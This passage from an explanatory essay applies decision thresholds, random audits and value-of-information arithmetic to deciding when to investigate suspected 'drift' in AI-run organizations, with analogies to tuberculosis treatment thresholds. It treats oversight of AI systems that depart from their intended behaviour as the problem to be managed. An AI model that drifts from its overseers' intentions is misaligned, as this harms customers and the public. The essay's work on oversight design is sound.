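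Random audits are the only one of these methods that also produces data on the base rate. Suppose investigators examine 60 randomly chosen organizations after a year of operation and detect every case of drift. They should expect to find 12 cases if the researchers are right, 3 if the scholars are right, and probably none if the auditors are right. The audits can also uncover kinds of drift that the indicators miss.

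However, most of these investigations would be unnecessary, and a clean result could be misleading. If investigators detect only one in three drifted organizations, they have a 36% chance of finding none even if the scholars' rate is correct. Few managers have 60 organizations to audit, and each would prefer that someone else pay for an estimate everyone can use. A regulator or an insurer seems better placed to commission the audits.

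A manager can calculate what a better prior would be worth before paying for more elicitation. It would be worth nothing with the simple alarm, because all three groups should follow that alarm anyway. Suppose instead that the manager uses the score with curves two points apart and thinks each group equally likely to be right. The average cost per organization would be 0.28 times the cost of a false alarm with the best single cut-off, and 0.21 times if the manager knew the true rate. If a false alarm costs $50,000, an invented figure, knowing the rate would save about $3,400 per organization per year. Even if it revealed the exact rate, a $200,000 panel would have to serve about 60 organizations to pay for itself within a year.

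Replacing the score with the better indicator would save 0.24 per organization, more than three times as much as learning the exact rate. The calculation is somewhat circular, because it assumes how likely each group is to be right. It also leaves out other benefits of a panel, such as discovering a route to drift that nobody was monitoring. Still, it shows that a large disagreement may not be worth resolving.

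### Disagreement about costs

The cost ratio affects the threshold as strongly as the prior odds do. If a miss costs 100 times as much as a false alarm, the auditors' threshold falls from 19.9 to 2.0, almost the same as the scholars' threshold at a ratio of ten. If both errors cost the same, the auditors' threshold rises to 199.

Experts may disagree about how bad a missed case is relative to a false alarm as much as they disagree about the prior. De Rooij and colleagues found that most doctors would not treat suspected tuberculosis unless its probability was at least 20% to 50%, but the threshold calculated from the harms of the disease and the treatment was about 2% to 3%. The doctors' thresholds imply that a missed case is one to four times as bad as a needless treatment, while the calculated thresholds imply that it is 32 to 49 times as bad. In a study of 28 health professionals in Rwanda,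 the intuitive threshold was 52.5% and the calculated threshold was 2.7%, so the implied ratios differed 40-fold.

One explanation is that doctors feel worse about harm they cause than about harm they fail to prevent. In the Rwanda study, including regret and financial cost raised the calculated threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%. Managers may have a similar bias, since an investigation that finds nothing embarrasses whoever ordered it, while missed drift may never be discovered. The right ratio also depends on the organization. A drifting AI-run hospital unit could do far more harm than a drifting web shop, so its threshold should be lower even if both have the same prior.

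A board that cannot put a number on these harms can reverse the calculation, as Nixon and colleagues propose. If the probability of drift is p, an investigation is worthwhile when a miss is at least (1 − p)/p times as bad as a false alarm. After the invented alarm with a likelihood ratio of 20, a miss must be about ten times as bad as a false alarm for the auditors, and about equally bad for the scholars. For the researchers, an investigation is worthwhile even if a false alarm is nearly five times as bad as a miss. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* tests a way of eliciting thresholds by having people weigh the harms intuitively, and a board could try something similar.

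The people who set the ratio should not be the experts who supply the prior. Drift can harm customers and the public as well as the owners, so a regulator may reasonably choose a higher ratio than a board would. The analyst also needs to ask about the prior and the ratio separately. An expert who believes that 50 organizations in 1,000 drift, but considers a false alarm as bad as a miss, would investigate at a likelihood ratio of 19. The invented auditors, who believe that 5 in 1,000 drift and consider a miss ten times as bad as a false alarm, would investigate at 19.9. Anyone who saw only their decisions would conclude that they agreed about how common drift is.
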